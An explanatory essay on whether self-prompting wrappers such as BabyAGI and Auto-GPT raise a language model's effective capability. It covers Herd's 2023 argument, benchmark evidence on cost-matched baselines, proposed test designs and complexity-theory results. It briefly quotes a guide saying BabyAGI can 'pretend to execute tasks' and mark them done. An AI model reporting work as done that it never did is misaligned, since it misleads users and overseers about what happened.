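# Whether self-prompting wrappers make a language model substantially more capable

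## What a self-prompting wrapper does, and the 2023 claim about it

A self-prompting wrapper is a program that calls a large language model repeatedly, builds each new prompt partly from the model's earlier answers, and leaves the model unchanged. Other common names are scaffold and harness, and people often call the wrapper and model together an agent. The first widely known wrappers were BabyAGI and Auto-GPT, which appeared at the end of March 2023 and ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. A user typed a goal, and the program split it into tasks and sent them to the model one after another.

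In April 2023 Seth Herd, who had spent about twenty years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, argued that loops of this kind would make language models much more capable than they are alone. Some of his readers replied that a short script could add little of importance to a model that didn't already have the ability. The disagreement matters because training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing, while anyone who can call one can write a loop around it. If Herd is right, a model's abilities on the day of its release are a poor guide to what people will later get out of it.

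### One model call

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of fixed parameters, called weights. It takes in a text, called the prompt, and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Each run is called a forward pass, and the whole process from prompt to finished answer is one model call.

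The prompt and the answer must together fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account in one call. Text outside the window can affect the answer only through what the model learned from it in training.

A call does not change the model's weights, so nothing carries over to the next call unless it is in the prompt. If a user asks for a dinner menu and then, in a new call, for a grocery list to go with it, the model has no menu to work from unless the second prompt includes it. The software around the model makes a chat continuous by sending the earlier conversation along with each new message.

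A wrapper determines when to call the language model and what to put in each prompt. It also stores information needed in later calls, such as a list of tasks, a record of results, or files on a disk. The model inside the wrapper is called the core model.

### BabyAGI and Auto-GPT on one small goal

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a venture capital firm in Seattle, shared the first version of his agent on Twitter on 28 March 2023. He published a pared-down script of 105 lines as BabyAGI. Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, uploaded Auto-GPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March (Fortune, 2023).

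A dinner party serves to show how they work. The goal is to choose three appetisers, two main courses and two desserts, and to write a grocery list. BabyAGI would go about it like this:

1. The script takes the first task from its list. The user supplies that task together with the overall objective. It might be "list the decisions to make".
2. The script sends the model a prompt with the objective, the task and any stored results that seem relevant. Whatever text comes back counts as the result.
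3. The script stores the result in a vector database. Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, describe these records as embeddings: lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings, so that a later search can find related results.
4. In a second call, the script gives the model the objective, the latest task, its result and the tasks still waiting, and asks for new tasks. "Choose two desserts" might now join the list.
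5. A third call returns the tasks as a numbered list in order of priority. The script replaces the old list with this one and goes back to step 1.

Each round takes three calls to the same unchanged model, with a different prompt each time. Only the task list and the database carry over between rounds. The results are only text. If the next task is to buy the ingredients, the model writes something about buying ingredients, and the script marks the task as done. The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, a popular toolkit for linking prompts, says the agent can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". No step in the script checks whether the menu is finished, so the loop keeps running and adding charges until the user stops it.

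Auto-GPT added code that carries out actions the model chooses, such as web searches, and a further model call that criticises what the model has proposed. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, written after an afternoon with the code, lists the program's components as an initial prompt, a set of permitted actions, a history of messages and a workspace for files and code. The program's loop is a variant of ReAct, in which the model writes some reasoning, names an action and receives the outcome in its next prompt. Depending on how the model judges a subgoal, the program tries again or moves to the next one. By default, a person approved each action. A "continuous mode" removed that step, but the program's documentation advised against using it.

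A blogger at Thought Eddies gave Auto-GPT these dinner party goals. The program searched the web for recipes, found an article, and queried it for appetisers that were easy to prepare and could be made in advance. The model had added both requirements itself. The article did not contain an answer, and the run got no further, although the page seemed to include usable appetisers. A person would have dropped the question and picked three dishes. The blogger simplified the goal further and started again.

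### Herd's argument

Herd made his case in two posts. The first, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), lists ten quick points, most of them about the consequences for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Herd predicts there that the new loops will "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence of the core LLM". By effective intelligence he means the capability that model and wrapper show together. His reasoning is mostly in the second post, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (18 April 2023).

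Psychologists use the term executive function for the ways the brain steers its own processing, such as setting subgoals, noticing that a line of thought is going nowhere, and returning to the main aim after a distraction. Herd argues that in an ordinary chat, the user does all this for the model. The user has the goal, writes a prompt to serve it, judges the answer, and then either tries another prompt or builds on the answer. The model contributes fluent and knowledgeable language, which Herd likens to the fast, automatic side of human thought (System 1) without the slow, deliberate side (System 2).

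A script can prompt a language model in place of a user. It can have the model break a goal into subgoals, work on one of them, and then judge the result. Auto-GPT already did a crude version of each step, and Herd thought the fixes for its failures were obvious. To catch repetition, the script could prompt the model with "does the recent past seem repetitive to you?" and act on the answer. It could also paste the long-term goal back into the prompt at intervals to keep the model from drifting off task.

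Herd supports the claim with one experimental result, from a method called Recursive Criticism and Improvement. A script gives the model a problem, then prompts it to find errors in its answer, then prompts it for a new answer. Herd reports that this improved performance dramatically, and he treats the method as a simple case of executive function supplied from outside the model.

Herd compares the context window to human working memory, which holds the goals and information in use, and retrieval from a database of earlier steps to episodic memory, the recall of particular past events. He expected retrieval both to make up for forgetting and to keep distracting material out of the prompt, since GPT-4 seemed to him to work better with a short, relevant prompt than with a full context window. As a demonstration, he cites an experiment in which GPT-powered characters in a small virtual world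 stored their experiences and wrote summaries of the important ones.

He then claims that these functions strengthen one another, which is why he predicts a "dramatic" effect rather than just a "useful" one. In his example, an agent fails to order a hairbrush, and an extra model call works out which part of the job was hard. That finding becomes the search term for memory. If the trouble was placing the order, the search brings back earlier orders on similar websites. If the agent could not find a hairbrush at all, the search brings back occasions when one appeared under another name. The agent can use these memories in its next attempt. This is plausible, but the argument rests on human psychology and an invented case. The functions could also weaken one another, since a wrong diagnosis would fetch the wrong memories and put them in the next prompt.

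The last part of the case is that wrappers are easy to build and improve. Herd estimated that the first versions took about three days to build, with GPT-4 writing all of BabyAGI's code, and inferred that improvements might come more easily than people would have guessed. New ideas needed no large computing budget, so individuals and small firms could contribute. This is the weakest part of the argument. The short build time shows that the basic loop is simple, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to make the loop reliable, and people who tried it in those weeks were finding that difficult.

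### His caveats, and what early users found

Herd hedged more than his phrase about dramatic enhancement suggests. He called the existing programs "pretty limited and error-prone" and presented his claim as a forecast of near-term progress, not a report of results. He did not know how well Auto-GPT's memory worked, and he described the memory systems' capabilities as largely untested. He also allowed that the time and money needed to call the best models could hold the approach back, and that ordinary progress on large models might overtake it. When pressed in the comments, he said wrappers would "definitely add cognitive capacity" and "might easily add a lot". The second claim is the one worth debating. Looking back at the post later, Herd found that progress had been somewhat slower than he expected.

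Early reports gave the claim little support. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AutoGPT*, wrote that same month that the program had accomplished almost nothing. It got distracted or confused, fell into loops and left work half done. Some users found it good for market research, but the successes seemed confined to things that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could do anyway, with perhaps less prodding from the user. Mowshowitz still expected rapid improvement, because nobody had yet tried the obvious fixes.

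One of Herd's commenters spent several days with both programs and was surprised at how hard it was to get useful multi-step work out of them. Even writing blog posts from a list went off track in a way that ordinary chats did not. The commenter concluded that they had underestimated how much their own constant corrections contributed in a chat. This supports Herd's starting point, that the user supplies something the model lacks, but it also suggests that the user's contribution is too large and subtle for a few scripted prompts to replace.

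### The minimal-wrapper objection

Another commenter in the same thread went further and argued that Auto-GPT's failures are evidence of the model's limits, and that a better wrapper would not change much. The commenter claimed that a model with "transformative" capabilities, meaning roughly the power to change the world on a large scale, will show them "out of the box, or given just a minimal self-prompt wrapper", and that "no simple wrapper is going to make it transformative" if it lacks them.

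The commenter's claim rests on the view that a model's thinking happens inside the forward passes, and that the English monologue a wrapper passes from call to call is a separate and much weaker process. On this view, a generally intelligent model would notice the opportunity the wrapper gives it and learn to put its real reasoning into words, so even the crudest loop would work. GPT-4 did not do this, and because the fault lies in its frozen weights, rearranging the prompts cannot fix it. So if the first naive wrapper around a new model gets nowhere, people can probably stop worrying about that model.

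Herd replied that a couple of weeks without success did not mean the approach had failed, and that the improved wrappers would one day run on GPT-6. The commenter answered the second point by repeating that GPT-6 would manage with a minimal wrapper or not at all.

Other readers disputed the premise that details hardly matter. One had long been trying to get ChatGPT to run extended games of Dungeons & Dragons. With no wrapper, the game went well until the model lost the earlier part of the story. Summarising the conversation whenever the context window filled up, then restarting from the summary, worked much better but lost details each time. The reader then used a second instance of the model as a "secretary", which pruned the text after every exchange to keep what was recent or important. This worked more smoothly than the summaries. The core model stayed the same, and the quality of play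 depended on how its context was managed. Another reader argued that because GPT-4 cannot learn from anything that does not fit into its context, the design of whatever makes up for that "can well be crucial".

The two sides are partly talking about different things. The objector is discussing the threshold to artificial general intelligence, a system about as broadly capable as a human being. The objector grants that tinkering would improve Auto-GPT "somewhat" and widen its uses, and even that a clever wrapper might let anyone write complex software. Herd agreed that no improvement to Auto-GPT would turn GPT-4 into a human-level system. Both could therefore be right even if a wrapper made a model much more successful at long tasks.

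Herd and the objector disagree about how much the wrapper's design matters for a given model, which can be tested. The objector expects a bare loop to bring out most of what the model can do, so simple and elaborate wrappers should perform similarly. Herd expects large differences. In April 2023, the only evidence anyone had was one model failing in one wrapper, which can't settle the question because either a weak model or a poor wrapper would produce that result. Settling it requires testing the same model in several wrappers.

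### The three functions

Herd's first post names what the wrapper is supposed to add: executive function, reflective thought, and episodic memory for tasks.

In a wrapper, executive function means setting subgoals, monitoring progress, breaking out of unproductive loops and deciding when to stop. BabyAGI calls the model to create new tasks and prioritize them, which sets subgoals but does little for the other three.

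Reflection is a vaguer word, and the part of it that experiments can isolate is self-criticism, which means prompting a model to find faults in its own output and then revise it. Auto-GPT's critique call is an early example. Herd's second post counts self-criticism as another kind of executive function, but it should be considered separately because a model might be good at dividing up a job and bad at finding its own mistakes.

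Task memory is a record of earlier steps or tasks that the wrapper stores outside the model and adds back to the prompt when relevant. BabyAGI used a vector database for this from the start. Auto-GPT's developers added task memory within weeks of its release, as a commenter under Herd's first post noted.

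## How to tell whether a wrapper has raised a model's capability

Herd predicted a gain in "effective intelligence", but a higher score inside a wrapper could mean several things, some of which would support his prediction much more than others. An experiment can test the prediction only if it specifies the kind of gain, the unit and the baseline the wrapper has to beat.

### Three readings of the claim

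The weakest reading of "more capable" is that the wrapper draws out ability the model already has. The model could have produced the same answer with a better prompt or a few more tries, and the wrapper makes that answer more likely. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) gives an example using base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 34% of tasks inside a wrapper called ASAP. The version trained as an assistant solved 49% inside SWE-agent. Because the wrappers differ, the gap does not measure what the extra training added. But the base model already edited and tested code in many of its runs, and was weakest at recovering from errors and completing tasks.

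A stronger reading is that the model and wrapper together can do something no single call could. This is trivially true of tasks like browsing the web or operating laboratory equipment, which a bare model can't do. The claim is interesting when a task requires only thinking and the loop succeeds where a single call cannot.

On the strongest reading of the claim, a wrapper makes a model better at unfamiliar tasks in general, including ones the wrapper's developers never considered. Herd's comparison with human executive function holds only if this reading is true, since executive function helps a person with almost any job. Even if only the weakest reading is true, a model's scores on its release day are a poor guide to its capability.

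### Units for the size of a gain

Most papers report gains in percentage points, which are easy to understand but hard to compare because a point matters more when the starting score is high. Going from 94% to 95% removes a sixth of the remaining failures, while going from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth.

Measuring gains in log-odds partly corrects for differences in starting success rate. The log-odds of a success rate p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A rise from 30% to 50% is a gain of 0.85 in log-odds, and a rise from 94% to 95% is a gain of 0.19. The first gain is twenty times as large in percentage points but only about 4.4 times as large in log-odds. The measure is unreliable at the extremes, because any rise from 0% is an infinite gain, and near 100% one or two tasks can change the result a great deal.

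An equivalent-model shift measures a wrapper's gain by finding a better model that gets the same score without the wrapper. If an older model with the wrapper matches its successor without it, the shift is one model generation. This gives "substantially more capable" a concrete meaning, but some generations improve more than others, and the result depends on which models are available for comparison.

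The compute-equivalent gain puts the same idea on a continuous scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined it in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C, and measure its score without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the second score without the technique.
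4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means that the technique improved performance on that benchmark as much as five times the training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues used scores from published papers rather than running their own experiments. The papers covered many techniques, including wrappers, fine-tuning and tool use. Most results were above 5, and some were above 20.

LATS is a wrapper that searches through a tree of candidate answers, tests them and prompts the model to reflect on the failures. In its developers' tests on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, GPT-3.5 inside LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. GPT-4 took an estimated ten times as much compute to train, so LATS improved GPT-3.5 on this benchmark by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute per problem as an ordinary prompt,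 because it tried five candidates at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each.

Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain equivalent to about 400 times the training compute on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. They assumed that a tenfold increase in training compute accounted for the 15-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. LATS beat a simpler agent by 39 points, and 10 to the power 39/15 is about 400. They call the estimate very uncertain, and two data points are too few to support such a long extrapolation. The same kind of extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million for a mathematics model that combined fine-tuning with majority voting.

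The measure has other weaknesses, most of which its inventors point out. Its value can change with the size of the model. It becomes very large when more training barely improves scores on the chosen benchmark, and researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method looks best. If a bare model can't attempt the task, the measure is meaningless, so it can't be used for the second reading. For such tasks, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another. Raw success rates, with log-odds beside them, are the safest figures to report because readers can calculate the others from them.

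### Extra spending

A wrapper usually makes many calls where the plain model makes one, so it has to be compared with the plain model given the same number of calls. Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds 30% of the time, and a perfect checker can recognise a correct answer. Five independent attempts all fail 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power), so at least one succeeds 83% of the time. A wrapper that makes five calls and raises the success rate from 30% to 70% therefore does worse than asking the plain model the same question five times and using the checker to pick the answer.

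That figure is an upper limit. If the model always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, repeated attempts leave the score at 30%. Real sets of tasks lie somewhere in between, so experimenters have to run the repeated attempts instead of calculating the result. The result also depends on the checker, and real checkers fall between a perfect checker and none at all. With no checker and only two possible answers, a majority vote among five attempts that are each right 30% of the time would be right 16% of the time, because the wrong answer usually wins.

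In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) applied this argument to the leading coding agents of the time. They re-ran three published designs on HumanEval: LATS; Reflexion, which prompts the model to reflect on why its code failed; and LDB, which adds a debugging stage. They also wrote some very simple baselines for comparison. "Retry" calls the model up to five times, stopping when the code passes the example tests in the problem statement. "Warming" does the same but, after the first attempt, raises the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. They scored the final code on separate tests. The table gives averages over five runs, with the cost of one pass through all 164 problems.

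| System | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 in LATS | 80.4% | $9.49 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4 with retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4 with warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| GPT-4 in Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| GPT-4 in LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| GPT-4 in LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best agent's score at well under half the cost, while LATS cost more than fifty times as much as warming and scored lower. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown that planning, reflection or debugging caused the reported gains in code generation.

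The table also casts doubt on the estimate that LATS gives a compute-equivalent gain of more than 10. In this re-run, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored well below GPT-4 alone. If the gap between the two bare models comes from a tenfold difference in training compute, LATS improved GPT-3.5 about as much as 2.6 times the training compute would. With the June 2023 versions of both models, which Kapoor and colleagues also tested, the figure is about 1.6.

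Simple loops can still help. Retry and warming are small wrappers, and warming beat a single GPT-4 attempt by 3.6 points (0.46 in log-odds) for about a quarter more money. The more elaborate parts added no measurable improvement, but they had little room to do so on HumanEval, where GPT-4 solved nine in ten problems without help. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such methods might help on harder programming tasks.

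Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, reached a similar result on reasoning questions. Their baseline was self-consistency, which samples many chains of thought independently and takes the most common final answer. They limited each question to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens and compared self-consistency with Reflexion, prompts that ask for a plan first, and a debate in which six copies of the model answer over three rounds. Self-consistency usually matched or beat the others on 100 problems from each of five datasets, which covered mathematics, common sense and HotpotQA. It clearly lost only on HotpotQA, to a planning prompt that also used self-consistency.

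Debate did badly because each copy read the others' answers, which made the answers more alike with each round. Later calls therefore added less than independent ones would have. Each round also used more tokens than the last, since every copy had to reread the discussion. The 18 calls of a debate therefore cost much more than 18 independent samples, which is a good reason to compare methods at equal tokens or money rather than at equal numbers of calls.

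Wang and colleagues found one strong exception, the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With GPT-4, tree of thoughts, a method that proposes partial solutions and has the model judge which to pursue, beat every other strategy by a wide margin. The others had stopped improving long before, so a bigger budget would not have helped them, as the second reading predicts. With GPT-3.5, tree of thoughts did worse than self-consistency.

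Both papers tested models from 2023 and early 2024, mostly on questions short enough to answer in a single response. They are good evidence that researchers had been crediting clever designs with gains that came from using more compute. They provide much less evidence about long jobs, where a wrapper has to keep track of what it has already done.

### Tools, familiar tasks, leaked answers and weak baselines

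A wrapper can also raise a model's score by giving it tools, without making it better at directing its own work. The survey by Davidson and colleagues includes Toolformer, a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On factual, mathematical and date questions, it beat a version of GPT-3 trained with about twenty times the compute. A calculator can explain a gain in arithmetic even if planning and memory contribute nothing. Researchers can control for this by giving the comparison system the same tools through the simplest loop that can operate them.

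Developers can also build knowledge of the test into the wrapper. Kapoor and colleagues describe STeP, which led the rankings on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. It completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than double the score of the best agent in the benchmark's original paper. It relied partly on written procedures for particular WebArena tasks. For instance, it reached a user's profile on the copy of Reddit by adding a fixed ending to the web address. This was reasonable because its developers wanted to handle tasks known in advance, but the score is weak evidence of how well STeP would do on unfamiliar websites.

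The control is to test the wrapper on tasks its developers have not seen. How different those tasks must be depends on the claim: someone who claims general skill on the web should hold out whole kinds of task, and someone who claims skill across domains should hold out whole domains. Kapoor and colleagues judged eight benchmarks to be aimed at a whole domain, and only one of these had or planned a suitable held-out set. Neither of the two general-purpose benchmarks did.

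A subtler error is to give the wrapper information about the correct answer. Some versions of Reflexion rely on an oracle, a signal that the program has reached the right answer. The program can then keep every correct answer and retry only the wrong ones, which a user who didn't know the answers couldn't do. Wang and colleagues found that Reflexion with an oracle easily beat self-consistency, but the advantage disappeared when GPT-4 judged the answers itself. The wrapper and the baseline should receive the same feedback, and only feedback that would be available in real use. For example, tests printed in a problem statement are fair if both systems may run them.

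Help from a person can also make a wrapper look more capable than it is. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's score on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. In Auto-GPT's default mode, a person approves its actions, and that person could likewise account for a good deal of a demonstration's success.

The last confound is a weak baseline prompt. In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues kept the same document-finding program for HotpotQA and changed only its prompts. Llama-3-70B succeeded on 45% of questions with a bare prompt, 53% with instructions on how to format its searches, and 62% when worked examples were added. Experimenters who tested a wrapper against the bare prompt could wrongly credit it with those 17 points. The formatting instructions lowered GPT-3.5's score from 44% to 38%, so experimenters need to tune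 the baseline separately for each model, as carefully as they tune the wrapper. Published comparisons often don't take this care. In the papers that Kapoor and colleagues checked, some of the reported baseline scores were below the lowest of five re-runs, and many of the reported agent scores were above the highest.

### Why the wrapper has to be public

Readers can't check any of these controls if a score comes with only the model's name. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scores are not valid for comparing models on long tasks. It cites SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, where six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard wrapper. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest of those scores, 45.9%, but reached 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding wrapper. A reader who saw only the 55.4% would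 probably attribute the whole score to the model.

The proposed remedy is to publish a "Harness Card" with each score. It would list the available tools, what the wrapper puts in the context window, when it retries or stops, how it checks answers, its budget, and where people can intervene. Evaluators would then either use one wrapper for every model or test each model with each wrapper. The second design needs only two models and two wrappers to show whether a wrapper helps one model more than another.

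Changing the model can reverse the ranking of two wrappers. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared three coding agents on open-weight models. OpenCode scored highest on GLM-5.3 Flash, but another agent, pi, scored highest on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, so a test with only one model could have ranked either agent first.

In a three-by-three grid of models and wrappers, Zhang and colleagues found that wrappers moved scores more than models did. The size of that difference depends on which models and wrappers are compared, and their selection favoured the wrappers because the models had similar scores while the wrappers ranged from minimal to elaborate. Disclosing the wrapper would be worthwhile even if its effect were much smaller, because readers can't separate its effect on a score from the model's without knowing which wrapper was used.

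### How many tasks a comparison needs

Small benchmarks can't detect moderate gains. If two systems face separate random sets of tasks and have true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of tasks each one needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Distinguishing a 50% success rate from 55% takes about 1,560 tasks per system, while distinguishing 50% from 70% takes about 90. These figures assume a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. An experiment with 100 tasks per system can therefore detect a 20-point gain but will usually miss a 5-point one.

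Giving both systems the same tasks makes the comparison more efficient. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't help to separate them, so what matters is how often they disagree. Suppose the wrapper alone solves 15% of the tasks and the baseline alone solves 10%. The difference is still five points, but about 780 shared tasks are now enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing of this kind for every comparison. (One worked example there puts the saving at a third when the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5. The paper's own formula gives a half, in line with the figures here.)

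Repeated runs also help, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this run-to-run variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so averaging over many runs can reveal differences several times smaller than a single run can.

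Related tasks widen the margin of error, because ten bugs from one program provide less information than ten bugs from ten programs. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the margin. Many published margins are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%.

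### A test of Herd's claim

A fair test has to give Herd's three functions a chance to show their value, while allowing for the possibility that a bare loop does just as well. It could run as follows:

1. Choose at least three core models of different strengths and fix their versions and settings.
2. Let the developers finish the wrapper, publish it and freeze it. Only then does someone else draw the hidden tasks, including some from domains the developers did not work on.
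3. Build eight versions of the wrapper, with executive function, self-criticism and task memory each switched on or off in every combination. The version with all three off is a plain loop with a well-tuned prompt.
4. Give every version the same tools, the same feedback and the same budget of tokens for each task. A version that finishes early spends the rest on fresh attempts, choosing among them with whatever checker the others have.
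5. Repeat the comparison at several budgets, to see whether the plain loop keeps improving or levels off.
6. Run one version twice under two different labels. Any "gain" between the two runs shows how much noise the experiment contains.

All eight combinations are necessary because Herd claimed that the functions strengthen one another. Removing one function at a time from the full wrapper would show whether each helps when the others are present, but not how much each adds alone.

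A well-funded group could afford the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, a little under $2 per run. At that price, one pass over 780 tasks in eight versions on three models would cost roughly $35,000. Repeated runs and larger budgets would multiply that cost.

The experimenters should decide beforehand how large a gain counts as substantial. A sensible threshold is the difference in performance between one core model and the next better one, both in the plain loop. The results would strongly support Herd's claim if the full wrapper beat the plain loop by at least that much at equal cost, on most of the models and in the unfamiliar domains. If the plain loop had also levelled off, so that spending more on it would not close the gap, the results would also support the second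 reading. A combined gain in log-odds larger than the sum of the separate gains would support his argument that the functions strengthen one another.

The claim that Herd makes a model substantially more capable would be refuted if the gain disappeared when the plain loop had the same budget. The claim would become much narrower if the gain appeared with only one model, or only on the kinds of task the developers had practised on. Even a paired test on 100 tasks can miss a ten-point gain about half the time, so failing to find a difference is not enough to refute the claim. To count against Herd, the experiment has to be large enough for its margin of error to exclude any gain that the experimenters had agreed to call substantial.

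## Why many calls can compute what one call cannot

A wrapper might let a model solve problems that no single call could solve, however good the prompt. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or circuitry needed to solve them, gives a reason to expect this for some problems. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that can do only a little computation before producing its next token, and the argument starts from this limit.

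### Computation per token

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once to produce each token. Each layer processes all the positions in the text in parallel. A longer prompt adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so a model with 60 layers carries out 60 rounds of processing per token whether the prompt has ten words or ten thousand.

This is a handicap when each step of a problem depends on the one before. Someone following a ball under shuffled cups has to update its position after every swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand updates. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists several such problems that a transformer can't solve in general if it has to answer immediately. Two examples are simulating a machine that updates its state with each symbol it reads, and deciding whether a network of one-way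 links contains a route from one point to another. These limits depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept but nobody has proved.

A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, relaxes the limit, because each forward pass can continue from where the last one stopped. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds for an input of n tokens:

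| Length of the chain | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Little more than with no chain, and still not route-finding in general |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
| About n² | Route-finding in a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of n) |

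These results describe what an idealised transformer could achieve with the right weights, assuming its numerical precision rises slightly as the text gets longer. Training may never find those weights. A single call can already include a long chain of thought, so a wrapper adds computing power only if the model's chain is too short for the problem or the context window is too small to hold the work.

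### Memory outside the context window

A deterministic model that reads at most a fixed length of text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, so it can't solve problems whose working notes grow without limit. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that outside storage removes this restriction. The experiment connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights frozen, to a store of named values. In each cycle, a short program fetched a prompt from the store, filled in the current values, called the model and saved any new values from its answer. The program did only simple pattern matching, so that it could not do the computing itself.

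Together, the model and the store simulated a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any algorithm given enough memory and time. The proof was mostly checking the model's output in the 29 cases that could arise. A printed list of the 29 correct outputs could have replaced the model, so universality requires little of it. Even so, some models Schuurmans tried failed, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably handle instructions with an "else" branch.

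Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) later removed the separate store in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. In their setup, gemini-1.5-pro-001 read a long string through a sliding window, and each output was added to the end of the string. With one system prompt, the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system.

Universality means that a correct program exists for any computable task, but someone still has to write it, and it may take too long to run in practice. *The Library Theorem* (2026) adds that the work needed to retrieve anything from the outside memory depends on how that memory is organised.

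Beren Millidge's essay *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers* (2023), written in the same month as Herd's posts, compares a wrapped model to an ordinary computer. The model is the processor, the prompt is the working memory, the vector database is the disk, and the wrapper's code is the program. Millidge likened techniques such as reflection to the instructions of an early assembly language. Like Herd, he expected far better programs to follow because they take little effort to write. The comparison is weakest on reliability, as Millidge acknowledged, because a model does not carry out operations exactly, as a processor does.

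Wrappers also differ in how much they get out of a limited context. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, compared three arrangements for a context of S tokens:

- A plain chain of thought has to stop after about S steps.
- A wrapper that periodically replaces the chain with a summary can continue for longer, and can solve any problem that needs no more than about S units of memory.
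- A model that can call fresh copies of itself on subproblems, and receives only their answers, can solve problems that take a time exponential in S. The wrapper stores the callers' unfinished work, so no single context has to hold it all. The calls still take exponential time.

Yang and colleagues also proved that more elaborate controllers can't solve a wider class of problems than this simple call-and-return scheme if the context size and the depth of nesting stay the same. That gives some support to the commenter who told Herd that a minimal wrapper would be enough. But the proof leaves out constant factors, which may determine whether a real job succeeds.

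According to *Transcript-Managed Transformers* (2026), a loop that carries forward only a fixed-size summary remains a machine with a fixed number of states, however long it runs. To get past that limit, the wrapper needs storage that can grow and return the exact text.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, tested a small loop with exact storage on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. Without the loop, a model received the whole expression and could write out its reasoning before answering. In the loop, one call chose the next operation, and code copied out that operator and its two numbers. A second call calculated the result, and the code wrote it back into the expression.

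On expressions with 30 operators, the loop beat the plain call by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions it sometimes did no better, or did worse, because every extra call could introduce a mistake. Across all lengths, the loop raised GLM4.5-air's score from 72.9% to 83.4%. The model's mathematical failures fell from 341 to 126, but its truncated or badly formatted answers rose from 11 to 90. The loop made about 60 calls on the longest expressions and the plain condition one, so part of the advantage might disappear if the plain model could use as much computation.

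### Finding a route one link at a time

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) make the argument precise with the route-finding problem in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. For example, the task might be to decide whether a route leads from A to F in a network of six points with the one-way links A→B, A→C, C→D, D→A, D→F and E→F.

Each model call receives the network and two of its points, and only has to determine whether a direct link leads from one to the other. The wrapper keeps a visited set of every point reached so far and a frontier of the points reached in the latest round. In each round, it queries the model about every possible link from a frontier point to an unvisited one.

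| Round | Frontier | Links queried | Links found | Visited set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | From A to B, C, D, E and F | A→B, A→C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C | From B and from C to D, E and F | C→D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D | From D to E and F | D→F | A, B, C, D, F |
| 4 | F | From F to E | None | A, B, C, D, F |

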